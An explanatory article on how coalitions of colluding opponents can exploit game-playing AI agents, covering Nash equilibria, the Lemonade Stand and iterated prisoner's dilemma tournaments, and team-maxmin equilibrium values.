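# Exploitation of AI agents by colluding coalitions and adversarial teams

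## Agents, opponents and coalitions: the terms needed

An AI agent that plays poker, bids in auctions or trades shares may lose heavily to two opponents who act together, even if no single opponent can beat it. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) lists auctions, poker and financial markets as settings where collusion is already a problem. It is frowned on in auctions, against the rules in poker and sometimes a crime in financial markets. A company that deploys an agent in such a setting needs to know how much a group could take from it. So do the operators of the poker site or auction, and any customer or regulator who is told that the agent is "robust" and needs to know which opponents that covers.

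The terms for this come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### Games, strategies and equilibria

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defined a game in the form still used today. A game has players, each player has a set of strategies, and a payoff function gives every player a number for every combination of strategies. Rock-Paper-Scissors has two players with three strategies each, and the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random, for instance by giving each of the three moves a probability of one third. The payoff of a mixed strategy is an average. Below, "winning" and "losing" always mean on average, over many plays.

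A player in this sense is a seat in the game, and an agent is whatever sits in it. Chess has two players, White and Black, and a chess program is one agent that can take either side. A tester has to try the agent in every seat, because the agent needs a separate strategy for each.

In a zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to zero. Poker is zero-sum if the house takes no fee, because each player's winnings come from other players' losses. Games whose payoffs add up to another fixed number work the same way, since subtracting a constant from the payoffs doesn't change anyone's best move. In a general-sum game, the total can vary. For example, if two players each pick *a* or *b*, and both earn 1 if they match and nothing otherwise, they succeed or fail together.

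An extensive-form game is written as a tree of successive moves, marked to show what each player cannot see. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, gives Rock-Paper-Scissors as an example. The first player writes a move on paper and lays it face down, the second does the same, and then both turn the papers over. The second player moves from one of three possible positions in the tree but cannot tell which.

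A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff when everyone else's strategies are fixed. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, Paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays Rock. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium of Rock-Paper-Scissors, each player chooses Rock, Paper or Scissors with equal probability. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium.

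Researchers usually measure the distance from equilibrium by NashConv. For a list of strategies *s*, it adds up what each player *i* could gain by switching alone to a best response:

NashConv(*s*) = Σᵢ [ max over *tᵢ* of *uᵢ*(*tᵢ*, *s₋ᵢ*) − *uᵢ*(*s*) ]

Here *uᵢ* is player *i*'s payoff, *tᵢ* is any strategy that player might switch to, and *s₋ᵢ* stands for everyone else's strategies. Suppose one player always plays Rock and the other mixes evenly, so each has an average payoff of 0. The Rock player cannot improve against an even mix, but the other could earn 1 by switching to Paper, so NashConv is 0 + 1 = 1. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, prefer to track the largest single gain, because the sum can stay the same while one player's possible gain grows. In one of their small games, a change of strategy lowers one player's possible gain from 1 to 0 and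 raises the other's from 1 to 2, so NashConv stays at 2. Both measures count only what a player could gain by switching alone.

### Why a Nash strategy is safe against one opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays its part of a Nash equilibrium has a floor under its payoff. Call the equilibrium strategies *s₁* for the agent and *s₂* for the opponent. Since *s₂* is a best response to *s₁*, no other strategy *t₂* earns the opponent more. Whatever the opponent earns, the agent loses, so no other strategy costs the agent more either:

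*u₁*(*s₁*, *t₂*) ≥ *u₁*(*s₁*, *s₂*) for every *t₂*.

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, determines how high that floor is. It shows that the most one player can guarantee equals the least the other player can limit it to. As the thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains, every equilibrium therefore gives the same payoff, so the agent can follow any of them. If neither seat has an advantage, or the players take turns in each seat, that payoff is zero, and the agent can do no worse than draw.

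Brown and Sandholm (2019) observe in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* that the programs which first beat the best humans at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate a Nash equilibrium. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees only that a player will not lose on average. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, playing each move with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent.

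### What a third player changes

In a three-player zero-sum game, the agent's loss equals the other two players' combined gain. An equilibrium limits what either opponent can gain alone, but not what they can gain together. It also does not prevent one opponent from making a move that leaves its own payoff unchanged but shifts money from the agent to the other. Nash acknowledged the first gap, basing his theory on what he called "the absence of coalitions".

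Rationality also does not determine what the other players will do. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) attributes this to the form of players' beliefs. With one opponent, a player's belief about that opponent is itself a mixed strategy, and two beliefs that justify each other form an equilibrium. With two opponents, a belief covers combinations of their moves. It may treat those moves as correlated, and two players may hold different beliefs about the third.

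The Lemonade Stand game illustrates these terms. In *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition*, Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder (2011) describe a round island with twelve spots, placed like the numbers on a clock. The game runs for 100 days. Each night three sellers choose their spots at the same time, without talking, and customers walk to the nearest stand. A seller earns the distance to the next stand clockwise plus the distance to the next one anticlockwise. If two sellers share a spot, they earn 6 each and the third earns 12. If all three share a spot, each earns 8. The total is always 24, so an equal share is 8.

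Stands at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form an equilibrium. Each earns 8 and none can do better by moving alone, so NashConv is zero. Stands at 1, 5 and 9 also form an equilibrium, as do stands at 3, 7 and 11. If three agents each compute a different one of these equilibria, they may choose 12, 1 and 11. Each agent is then playing its part of an equilibrium, but the one at 12 o'clock earns only 2. This mismatch cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game because, as Nash showed, equilibrium strategies there are interchangeable, meaning that any of one player's equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of the other's.

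Agreeing on the equilibrium does not make a seller safe either. If the sellers are again at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and the one at 4 o'clock moves to 1 o'clock, that seller still earns 8, but the one at 12 o'clock drops from 8 to 5 and the one at 8 o'clock gains the difference. If the other two sellers then act together and take 11 and 1 o'clock, the seller who stays at 12 o'clock earns only 2, while they earn 11 each. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a sandwich.

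It works only on a seller whose position the attackers can predict. A seller who picks a spot uniformly at random averages at least 6, whatever the other two do. The attackers can hold any third seller to exactly 6 by standing opposite each other, since that seller then earns the same at every spot. So 6 is the safe value of the game, the most that one seller can guarantee against two who coordinate.

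Programs from universities and companies found the milder attack without prompting. Two of the three players stood opposite each other in 67.6 percent of rounds in the 2009 competition and 96.7 percent in 2010, compared with about 22.9 percent under random play. At least one player scored below 6 in only 14.8 percent of rounds in 2009 and 1.6 percent in 2010, compared with 41.7 percent under random play. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that players who tried to sandwich an opponent may have lost more by missing out on a partnership than they gained from the sandwich.

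An agent that plays safe can be hard to exploit and still do badly because the others have paired off. In *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games*, Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues (2012) re-ran the first competition with a new program, TeamUP, that looks for an ally. TeamUP came first with an average of 8.58 a round, and an entry that played at random came last with 6.96.

### Collusion, cheating and common ownership

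Collusion is joint play that benefits the members of a coalition at the expense of others, using only moves and information that the rules allow. Mazrooei and colleagues distinguish it from cheating, which uses actions or information that the rules do not allow. In their poker example, two partners are cheating if they show each other their private cards. They are colluding if one raises whenever the other has just raised, whatever cards either holds. Each raise is legal on its own, but together they drive other players out of the hand. A site can try to stop cheating by closing the channel through which the cards leak, but for collusion it has only the moves to examine.

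Coalitions also differ in what holds them together. Separate agents that ally each keep their own payoff, have to find one another, and can leave. They may not need to exchange messages to ally. In the Lemonade Stand game, Munoz de Cote and colleagues describe alliances that form when one program stays put for several rounds and another detects this and moves to the opposite spot. Against a seller who picks spots at random, each ally averages 9 and the victim averages 6.

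One operator running many accounts is a different case, because the operator keeps all the winnings and no account can betray another. Brown and Sandholm treat the video game Dota 2, which pits five players against five, as a two-player game, since teammates want the same thing and can communicate freely. By that reasoning, an operator who controls three seats at a poker table and reads all three hands is a single player, though this is cheating in poker. Common ownership alone does not make accounts a single player. When five copies of Brown and Sandholm's poker program Pluribus played against one human, the copies had no information about who else was at the table, so they could not deliberately collude. A tester should therefore check what information the accounts can share and whose winnings each one is trying to increase, and treat common ownership only as a hint that they act as one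 player.

### What a tester has to settle

A claim about an agent's loss to a coalition means little until the tester has specified five things. Their order matters because each choice limits the next.

1. Who may collude? Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, make the list of permitted coalitions part of the definition of the game. If the list holds only single players, the test is the ordinary one for a Nash equilibrium. It grows quickly: an agent at a six-seat table faces five opponents, who can form 10 pairs and 26 groups of two or more.

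2. What do they share? Members may have nothing in common but the public record of play, or they may share a plan made beforehand, a source of random numbers, or their private information. Take two sellers who both want to sandwich a stand at 12 o'clock. With an agreed plan they take one side each and leave it 2. If each tosses a coin for the side, they land on the same spot half the time, the victim then earns 12, and its average is 7. The harshest assumption is a single opponent who controls all the other seats and sees everything they see.

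3. What do they want? They may want to hurt the agent, to earn as much as possible between them, or to earn as much as possible each. When the coalition includes every other player in a zero-sum game, hurting the agent and raising the joint total come to the same thing. With a bystander at the table they come apart, since the coalition may do better by robbing the bystander. Mazrooei and colleagues model a colluder as a player who counts its own winnings plus a fixed fraction of its partner's. Liu and colleagues assume that members can divide the proceeds among themselves, and measure coalition exploitability: the largest average gain per member that any permitted coalition can get by deviating jointly. At 12, 4 and 8 o'clock that figure is 3, because the sandwich lifts two sellers from 8 to 11. The victim's loss is 6. A report that gives one of these numbers should say which.

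4. How does the tester find their best attack? The tester holds the agent's strategy fixed and looks for the coalition's best response. In a small game a computer can work through the whole tree and find it exactly. In a large one that is out of reach, and the usual substitute is to train attackers by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. Trained attackers give a lower bound. If they take 5 from the agent, a coalition can take at least 5; if they take nothing, a better attack may still exist.

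5. From what baseline does the loss count? MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, start from what the agent earned with the opponents it trained against, usually copies of itself, and subtract what it earns against the worst new ones. They call the difference vulnerability, and they assume that the new opponents cannot correlate their moves, so even this definition carries an answer to the second question. Other testers might start from an equal share, or from the safe value. The choice can decide the verdict. A lemonade seller who earned 9 a round beside a training partner, and then earns 6 against two allies, has lost 3 by the first standard, 2 by the second and nothing at all by the third.

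## Why a test with one attacker misses a coordinated attack

A game with only two moves shows how an agent can pass every test against a single attacker and still lose to a pair. The agent under test, A, and two other players, B and C, each pick heads or tails at the same time. If all three match, nobody gains or loses. Otherwise, the player who picked differently loses 2 and the other two gain 1 each, so the game is zero-sum.

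### Two opponents who always match

Suppose all three toss fair coins. A is the odd one out in a quarter of the rounds, sides with exactly one other player in half of them, and matches both in the remaining quarter. A's average payoff is

¼ × (−2) + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.

A cannot improve on this alone. If A always picks heads, the other two coins show two heads a quarter of the time, two tails a quarter of the time, and one of each the other half, so A's average payoff is still 0. The same is true if A always picks tails, and it is true for B and C. Uniform play is therefore a Nash equilibrium, with a NashConv of 0.

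Now suppose B and C agree to pick the same side every time. Half the time A matches both and no one pays. The other half, A is the odd one out and pays 2. A loses 1 per round on average, and B and C gain 0.5 each, though A is playing as before and neither B nor C could have gained anything alone. They don't need a signal, because A's choices are a fair coin flip and "always heads" works as well as any other agreement.

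No other choice of strategies would remove the temptation. The payoffs add up to zero, so at least one player earns 0 or more. The other two can hold that player to −1 or less by both picking the side that player picks less often, so some pair can always gain at least 1 between them. In games like this, the best one can do is find a joint strategy that keeps the largest such gain small, which is the idea behind the minimum average-strong equilibrium of Liu and colleagues.

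### An attacker's gain and the victim's harm

In the next case, A always picks heads, while B and C start by tossing fair coins. Everyone still averages 0, but A is now predictable. The table gives the average payoffs when B alone, or B and C together, exploit this.

| What B and C do | A (always heads) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both toss fair coins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B picks heads, its best response; C tosses a coin | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
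| B picks tails to hurt A; C tosses a coin | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Both pick tails | −2 | +1 | +1 |

B's best response is heads, which always matches A's choice and earns B 1 whenever C's coin shows tails. A receives the same payment, and C pays them both. A tester who computes this best response finds that the attacker, B, gains 0.5 on average, but so does the victim, A.

B can hurt A by picking tails instead. This costs A and B 0.5 each per round, and C gains the total of 1. B has no reason to do this if it is playing alone for money, but it does if it shares winnings with C, because together they come out 0.5 ahead. If C picks tails too, A pays 2 in every round.

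So an attacker's gain and a victim's harm are different quantities. They are equal in a two-player zero-sum game, which makes it easy to treat them as equal in larger games too. NashConv adds up only the gains. When A plays heads and B and C toss coins, it is 1, because B and C could each gain 0.5 by switching to heads. Either switch would leave A better off. The sum doesn't include the attack that lowers A's payoff by 2.

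### Unavoidable and avoidable loss

Only part of that loss of 2 is A's own fault. Suppose B and C secretly toss one coin and both pick the side it shows. Whatever A does, A matches them half the time and loses 2 the other half, so no strategy guarantees A an average above −1. A can guarantee an average of at least −1 by tossing a fair coin. If B and C match, A averages −1, and if they differ, A sides with one of them and earns 1. The safe value against this pair is therefore −1. Of the 2 that A loses by always picking heads, 1 is what two coordinated opponents can take from any player in A's position, and the other 1 is due to A being predictable.

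The same split works in any game. Let *b* be the agent's baseline payoff, *v* the most that any strategy could guarantee against the coalition, and *w* what the agent's actual strategy earns when the coalition plays its most damaging joint strategy. Then

*b* − *w* = (*b* − *v*) + (*v* − *w*),

or in words:

loss to a coalition = unavoidable loss + avoidable loss.

The avoidable part is never negative, because *v* is the most that any strategy can guarantee and *w* is what one particular strategy guarantees. In the Lemonade Stand game, where the safe value is 6, the sandwiched seller loses 6, of which 2 is unavoidable and 4 is avoidable.

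Changing the baseline changes only the unavoidable part, which can be negative if the baseline is below the safe value. The avoidable part is the useful figure for comparing two agents in the same game. It is 0 for the agent that tosses a coin and 1 for the agent that always picks heads. The unavoidable part comes from the game itself, so further training won't remove it. If it is larger than an operator can accept, the operator has to change the rules or stay out of the game.

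The secret shared coin does matter, however, if A can adapt. With separate coins, B and C cannot guarantee taking as much from an opponent who knows how they play, and team-maxmin values measure the difference.

### Why self-play and one-player regrets share the blind spot

Many strong game-playing agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, which is called self-play. Brown and Sandholm describe how this worked for Pluribus. On each iteration, the algorithm picks one player, simulates a hand with everyone's current strategies, and reviews that player's decisions. For every action the player could have taken, it calculates how much better or worse the player would have done and adds the difference to a running total called the action's regret. Actions with higher regret then get a higher probability.

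The other players' strategies stay fixed during this calculation, so the algorithm measures what one player would have gained from a different action, but not what two players would have gained by changing together. If all three players in the odd-one-out game toss fair coins, every action has an average regret of zero, which gives the algorithm no basis for changing their strategies. The long-run guarantee has the same limit. Over many iterations, each player does as well on average as the best fixed strategy would have done against the opponents' actual play.

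Brown and Sandholm wanted Pluribus to beat human poker professionals consistently, and it did. This is good evidence about how it performs against opponents who play for themselves. They did not claim that its algorithm protects against coalitions, and they noted that the algorithm need not even reach a Nash equilibrium with more than two players.

Self-play may also settle on a worse strategy than the fair coin. If all three players pick heads slightly more often than tails, each of them does better by picking heads, and learners who follow their own payoffs will move to heads together. "All heads" is also an equilibrium, since a player who switches to tails alone loses 2. Its NashConv is 0, the same as for fair coins, so a tester who has only the summed regrets cannot tell the two kinds of agent apart. But an agent that has learned always to pick heads loses 2 per round to a colluding pair,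 twice as much as one that tosses a coin.

### How a search for attackers can stall

Freezing the agent and training attackers against it one at a time can also miss the coordinated attack. Suppose A is frozen on heads, and B and C start on heads. If B alone switches to tails, B loses 2 while A and C gain 1 each, so the attackers' joint payoff falls from 0 to −1. The switch is worse both for B and for the attackers as a team, and the same is true if C switches alone. The search therefore stops at all heads and finds no loss for A, although B and C would together take 2 per round from A if both switched.

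Each attacker's half of the plan is unprofitable without the other half. Telling the attackers to maximise harm to A, or their joint winnings, does not help from this starting point, because both fall if only one attacker switches. More training doesn't help either if only one attacker changes strategy at a time.

From other starting points, the outcome depends on the attackers' objective. Suppose B and C begin with fair coins and each tries to maximise its own payoff. B moves to heads and gains 0.5. C then does best by also playing heads, since it would lose 2 per round with tails. The search ends at "all heads", where the attack is worth nothing. If B and C maximise their joint payoff instead, B moves to tails, which raises the total from 0 to 0.5. C then moves to tails too, which raises the total to 2, and the search finds the full attack.

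If a search that changes one attacker's strategy at a time finds no attack, that result therefore depends on where the attackers started and what they were trying to maximise. A tester can vary both, but the direct remedy is to let the attackers change their strategies together. Independent learners sometimes form alliances on their own, but a test should not rely on that.

### What a ranking leaves out

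Tournament rankings have a related weakness, because an entrant's average score depends on who else entered. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes simulations of more than 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments. Strategies that had excelled in the best-known early tournament often failed against a wider variety of opponents. If no two entrants work together, winning a tournament is no evidence of how a strategy would perform against a coalition, however many opponents it faced.

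The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the early tournament around 1980, and a rerun in 2004 showed how such a ranking changes when a team enters.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but in the iterated version the same pair plays many rounds, and players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. Axelrod invited researchers to enter one program each in a tournament where every program played every other. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. It also won a second tournament and remained the leading strategy for two decades.

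### The team that won the 2004 rerun

For the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book on the subject, Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham and two colleagues repeated the competition. This time, researchers could enter several programs, and in some games a move might go wrong by accident. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) reports 223 entries.

A group at the University of Southampton used the new rule to enter a team, which Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each began every game with an agreed sequence that identified it as the team's leader or an ordinary member. An ordinary member that recognised the leader then cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points per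 round and the member nothing. Two ordinary members cooperated with each other. Against outsiders, ordinary members defected in every round, and the leader played tit-for-tat.

Accidental moves made recognition difficult. If each move goes wrong one time in ten, two players both complete a three-move sequence only 53 percent of the time, and a seven-move sequence only 23 percent of the time. But an outsider may play a shorter sequence by chance. The team used an error-correcting code from information theory, which spreads a short message over more symbols so that the receiver can still read it when some are wrong. Its seven-move sequence carried a four-symbol code word and tolerated one wrong move, which raised recognition to 72 percent.

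Southampton took the top three places. In the league without accidental moves, its top three programs scored 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511, according to Slany and Kienreich's *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The best program from outside the team scored 100,611. Many of Southampton's other programs finished at the bottom. Grossman reported 60 Southampton entries, but Rogers and colleagues describe four teams of 28, or 112 programs, just over half the field. The group later thought it had entered far more programs than it needed and that about 20 would have won.

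The team also affected the order among the outsiders. Fourth place went to a simple program called GRIM, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects for ever. It finished 7 points ahead of a more forgiving program that Slany and Kienreich had entered. They attribute GRIM's good result largely to the Southampton programs. GRIM gave up on these constant defectors at once, while the forgiving program lost points by repeatedly trying to restore cooperation. (GRIM had also played slightly more rounds.)

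Rogers and colleagues later ran an experiment that separates the leader's skill from the help it received. They added a team of five to a field of 18 standard strategies, with one move in ten going wrong, and a team member won 96 percent of the time. Against outsiders, the leader played almost identically to an ordinary tit-for-tat program, but it averaged 2.57 points per round while that program averaged 2.10. The strongest outsider averaged 2.22, down from 2.41 in a tournament without the team.

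### Sacrifice, harm and the critics

The distinction between gain and harm explains much of the argument that followed. If we ignore the opening sequence, two tit-for-tat players would earn 600 points each in a 200-round game without accidents. Against a Southampton member who always defects, tit-for-tat earns nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 199. No strategy can guarantee more than 200, so tit-for-tat could have avoided only 1 of the 401 points it loses. The member earns only 204 points, so, like the spoiler who picks tails, it gives up almost as much as it takes away.

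Sacrificing points to the leader also lowers the team's total. Two members earn 6 points per round between them when both cooperate, but only 5 when the leader defects and the other cooperates. This supports an objection raised at the time in *Tit for Tat*, a Princeton CITP blog post, that tit-for-tat apparently still outscored the average Southampton program. On that view, the team had merely exploited a contest in which only first place counted. *Evolving Group Strategies for IPD* (Hingston, 2010) likewise says that one member had to do very well and the other members' results were irrelevant.

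The objection is weaker when players sometimes make accidental moves. Two tit-for-tat players start punishing each other after one accidental defection, while team members who have recognised each other keep cooperating. In the experiment with a team of five, the whole team averaged 2.35 per round, more than any outsider. Its members gained more from cooperating with each other than they lost to the leader.

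Other critics doubted that such a team could last. *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004) argued that natural selection would remove the losing helpers that the winners depended on. *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004) added that the helpers had no incentive to take part, since a program that recognised the leader and defected against it would do better than one that gave in. Rogers and colleagues tested a team of five in formats designed to weed out weak players, again with accidental moves. The team won 94 percent of tournaments in which high scorers multiplied and 55 percent of those that removed the lowest scorer after every round. *Collective Strategies With a Master-Slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial-Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that, when players meet only their neighbours, teams of this kind beat tit-for-tat even when they start as a small cluster.

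The point about incentives still partly stands, because the helpers in all these formats were programmed to stay loyal. Separate agents might well refuse to be sacrificed, but a single operator, like the Southampton group, can sacrifice as many of its programs as it likes.

### What the organisers could do about it

Kendall told Grossman that the strategy was collusion but not cheating, because nothing in the rules forbade it. He conceded that, with multiple entries allowed, it was hard to say whether the strategy would have beaten tit-for-tat in the original competition. He also believed it would be impossible to prevent entrants from colluding.

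For the next competition, in 2005, the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs and added a league for single entries. Teams still won despite the limit. Southampton again won the league that included accidental moves, this time using a 15-move sequence that tolerated three errors, and Slany and Kienreich won the standard league with a leader and 20 helpers.

Slany and Kienreich had also tested how well the organisers could enforce such limits. In 2004 they openly submitted a leader with more than 11,000 helpers, and the organisers let in only one helper. But the pair also entered programs under the name of an invented Romanian student. These programs secretly worked with their own team, and nobody noticed. In 2005 one of them came fifth.

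Honest players can also appear to collude. In the 2005 single-entry league, Slany and Kienreich's program came a close second, and they suspected the winner of having helpers because two of the lowest-scoring programs kept cooperating with it while it defected against them. They then found that the same two programs had done this for their own entry, without any arrangement. Both leading programs had apparently triggered the behaviour by accident during ordinary play. Slany and Kienreich also proved that no general procedure can decide whether two programs collude, even given their source code. Their proof uses a simplified definition of collusion, in which one program defects over a given stretch of moves while the other cooperates.

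## Choosing how closely the attackers can coordinate: team-maxmin values

In the odd-one-out game, B and C can take 1 per round from any opponent if they share a secret coin, but not if they toss separate coins. So a tester who reports how much two attackers can take from an agent also has to report what the attackers can share, and when.

### Four levels of coordination

At the lowest level of coordination, the attackers agree on their strategies but make their random choices separately. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) gives the example of security agencies that protect the same place but cannot share information because of how they are organised. Among software attackers, this level fits programs that were trained together but run with separate random number generators.

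At the next level, the attackers also pick a joint plan at random before play. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, describes a team that writes several plans, each fixing what every member will do in every situation, and seals them in envelopes. Just before the game, the team picks one envelope at random, and the members follow that plan without talking. This fits partners who collude at a poker table, and the two defenders in bridge, who may not communicate privately during play. *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* gives other examples: bidders in auctions where communication is illegal, soldiers who have no time or means to talk in battle, and swindlers who work together in public.

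Software agents can easily coordinate this closely. Farina points out that the members don't have to meet before each game, because they can feed a shared signal such as the time into a random number generator and all get the same plan. The victim can read a clock too, so the members must keep the generator's settings secret, but they can store them in their code. If attackers had any chance to prepare together, a tester should assume they can share a random plan.

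The third level adds messages during play. Real channels are often slow or can carry little information, and some reach only part of the team. At the fourth level, every member always knows what any member knows, so the team is effectively a single player, like the operator who reads all three hands at a poker table.

A game based on one of Celli and Gatti's examples shows how much each level of coordination is worth to the team. An adversary secretly picks heads or tails. A spy on the team sees the choice but has no move. The spy's two teammates then each pick a side, and the team scores 1 if both match the adversary and 0 otherwise.

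| What the team can do | Average score it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| The two teammates toss separate coins | ¼ |
| The two teammates share a secret coin | ½ |
| The spy can send a message to one teammate | ½ |
| The spy can send a message to both | 1 |

If the teammates flip separate coins, each matches the adversary half the time, so both match in a quarter of the rounds. If they share a coin, they match or miss together, so both match in half the rounds. If the spy can reach only one of them, that teammate always matches and the other has to guess, so both again match in half the rounds. The spy's message therefore doesn't help a team that already has a shared coin.

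More coordination never lowers what a team can guarantee, because members can always ignore a shared coin flip or a message, but it doesn't always help. Celli and Gatti note that in games where every player sees all earlier moves, a team does equally well with full communication, a shared plan or neither. Coordination can help only when something is hidden, such as a private card or a simultaneous move.

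### The value with independent randomising

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the standard measure for the lowest level. Players 1 to *n* − 1 form a team with a common payoff *U*, and player *n* is the adversary, who loses what the team gains. Each member *i* picks action *aᵢ* with probability *sᵢ*(*aᵢ*). A team-maxmin equilibrium (TME) solves

max over *s₁*, …, *sₙ₋₁* of min over *aₙ* of Σ *U*(*a₁*, …, *aₙ*) · *s₁*(*a₁*) · … · *sₙ₋₁*(*aₙ₋₁*),

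where the sum runs over all combinations of the team's actions. The inner minimum means that the adversary knows the members' probabilities and picks the action that is worst for the team. It does not see how their coins land.

Farina works this out for the game above without the spy, which leaves three players with two actions each. Let the two team members pick heads with probabilities *x* and *y*. The team scores *xy* on average if the adversary picks heads and (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) if it picks tails, and the adversary chooses whichever is smaller. The product of the two scores is *x*(1 − *x*) · *y*(1 − *y*), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller score is at most ¼. The team gets exactly ¼ when both members flip fair coins, so the TME value is ¼.

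Von Stengel and Koller showed that every TME gives the team the same value and that no Nash equilibrium gives it more (recounted in Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023, *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*). Other Nash equilibria can be much worse for the team. If both members always pick heads and the adversary always picks tails, the team scores 0, and neither member can raise the score alone. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with the same values, ¼ in the best equilibrium and 0 in the worst. Attackers who share a goal but did not choose their strategies together may therefore get less than the TME value.

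Finding a TME is hard because the problem is not convex. In a convex maximisation problem, a strategy halfway between two others does at least as well as their average, so a search that keeps improving ends at the best solution. Here, two members who always pick tails guarantee 0, and two who toss fair coins guarantee ¼. Halfway between, each picks heads a quarter of the time, and the team guarantees only 1/16, less than the average of ⅛. This happens because the members' probabilities multiply, so halving both quarters the chance that both pick heads. Without convexity, a search can get stuck on a strategy that no small change improves, even if a better one exists. Basilico and colleagues note that the best probabilities may even be irrational, so fractions cannot express them exactly.

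### The value with a joint plan

If the members can draw a joint plan before play, the team chooses one probability for each plan. Celli and Gatti call the solution a team-maxmin equilibrium with a correlation device, or TMECor. When each member has only one decision to make, a joint plan is a list of actions *a*, one per member, and the problem is to choose probabilities *p*(*a*) that

maximise *v*, subject to *v* ≤ Σ *p*(*a*) · *U*(*a*, *aₙ*) for every action *aₙ* of the adversary.

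The probabilities must be at least 0 and add up to 1. In the three-player game without the spy, the team has four plans: heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails. The team scores only when both members match the adversary's pick, so the conditions are *v* ≤ *p*(heads-heads) and *v* ≤ *p*(tails-tails). The team does best by playing each of these two plans with probability ½, so the TMECor value is ½, twice the TME value.

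Because each unknown probability is multiplied only by a known payoff, this is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. The team can now play the half-and-half mixture of "both heads" and "both tails". Members with separate coins cannot reproduce it, because if each of them picks both sides some of the time, they sometimes fail to match. *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same point about programs that each follow their own policy.

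In a game with several moves, a plan has to cover every situation a member might face, so the linear program can become very large. If two members each have ten decisions with two options, they have 2²⁰ joint plans, or more than a million. The best mixture is therefore hard to compute, but it can consist of only a few plans. Celli and Gatti prove that a team never needs more plans than the adversary has sequences of moves. In *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021) tested games that included small versions of poker and found that a handful of plans is often enough if one member may randomise within each plan.

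Teammates who share a secret coin flip can also use it to encode their public moves so that only they can read them. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which chance picks a 0 or a 1 and shows it only to a sender. The sender announces a 0 or a 1 to everyone, and then a teammate and an opponent both guess what chance picked. The team wins 1 if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong, and loses 1 otherwise.

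Without a shared coin, the opponent can learn as much from the announcement as the teammate can, so the team averages −½, no better than if everyone guessed at random. With a shared coin, the sender tells the truth on heads and announces the opposite on tails. The teammate knows how the coin landed, so it is always right. The opponent is right only half the time, even if it knows the method, so the team averages 0. Poker partners could disguise the meaning of their bets this way, though a bet chosen as a signal may cost them chips.

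TME and TMECor both assume the team's members share one payoff. Celli and Gatti point out that such members have no reason to depart from the plan, whereas attackers who each keep their own winnings might have one.

### Both values in the odd-one-out game

In the odd-one-out game, B and C count as a team if they pool their winnings. Together they gain 2 if A is the odd one out, lose 1 if one of them is, and gain nothing if all three match. Suppose they toss separate coins that show heads with probabilities *x* and *y*, and let *s* = *x* + *y*. Their joint average is

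- 2 − 3*s* + 4*xy* if A picks heads,
- 4*xy* − *s* if A picks tails.

Since *xy* is never more than *s*²/4, the first is at most (*s* − 1)(*s* − 2) and the second at most *s*(*s* − 1). As *s* lies between 0 and 2, the first can be positive only if *s* is below 1, and the second only if *s* is above 1. A can therefore hold B and C to 0 or less, whatever coins they use. B and C can guarantee 0, for instance with fair coins, so the TME value is 0.

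With a shared fair coin, B and C average 1 whatever A does. They cannot guarantee more, because A's safe value is −1 and they gain only what A loses. The TMECor value is therefore 1.

The shared coin doesn't help the attackers in the Lemonade Stand game, because two sellers who stand opposite each other hold the third to its safe value of 6 even if they stay on the same two spots every day. Shared randomness helps only attackers who must be both unpredictable and coordinated.

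### The price of uncorrelation

Basilico and colleagues use the price of uncorrelation to measure how much a team loses when its members randomize separately. It is the TMECor value divided by the TME value, after scaling all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. In the three-player matching game, it is ½ divided by ¼, or 2.

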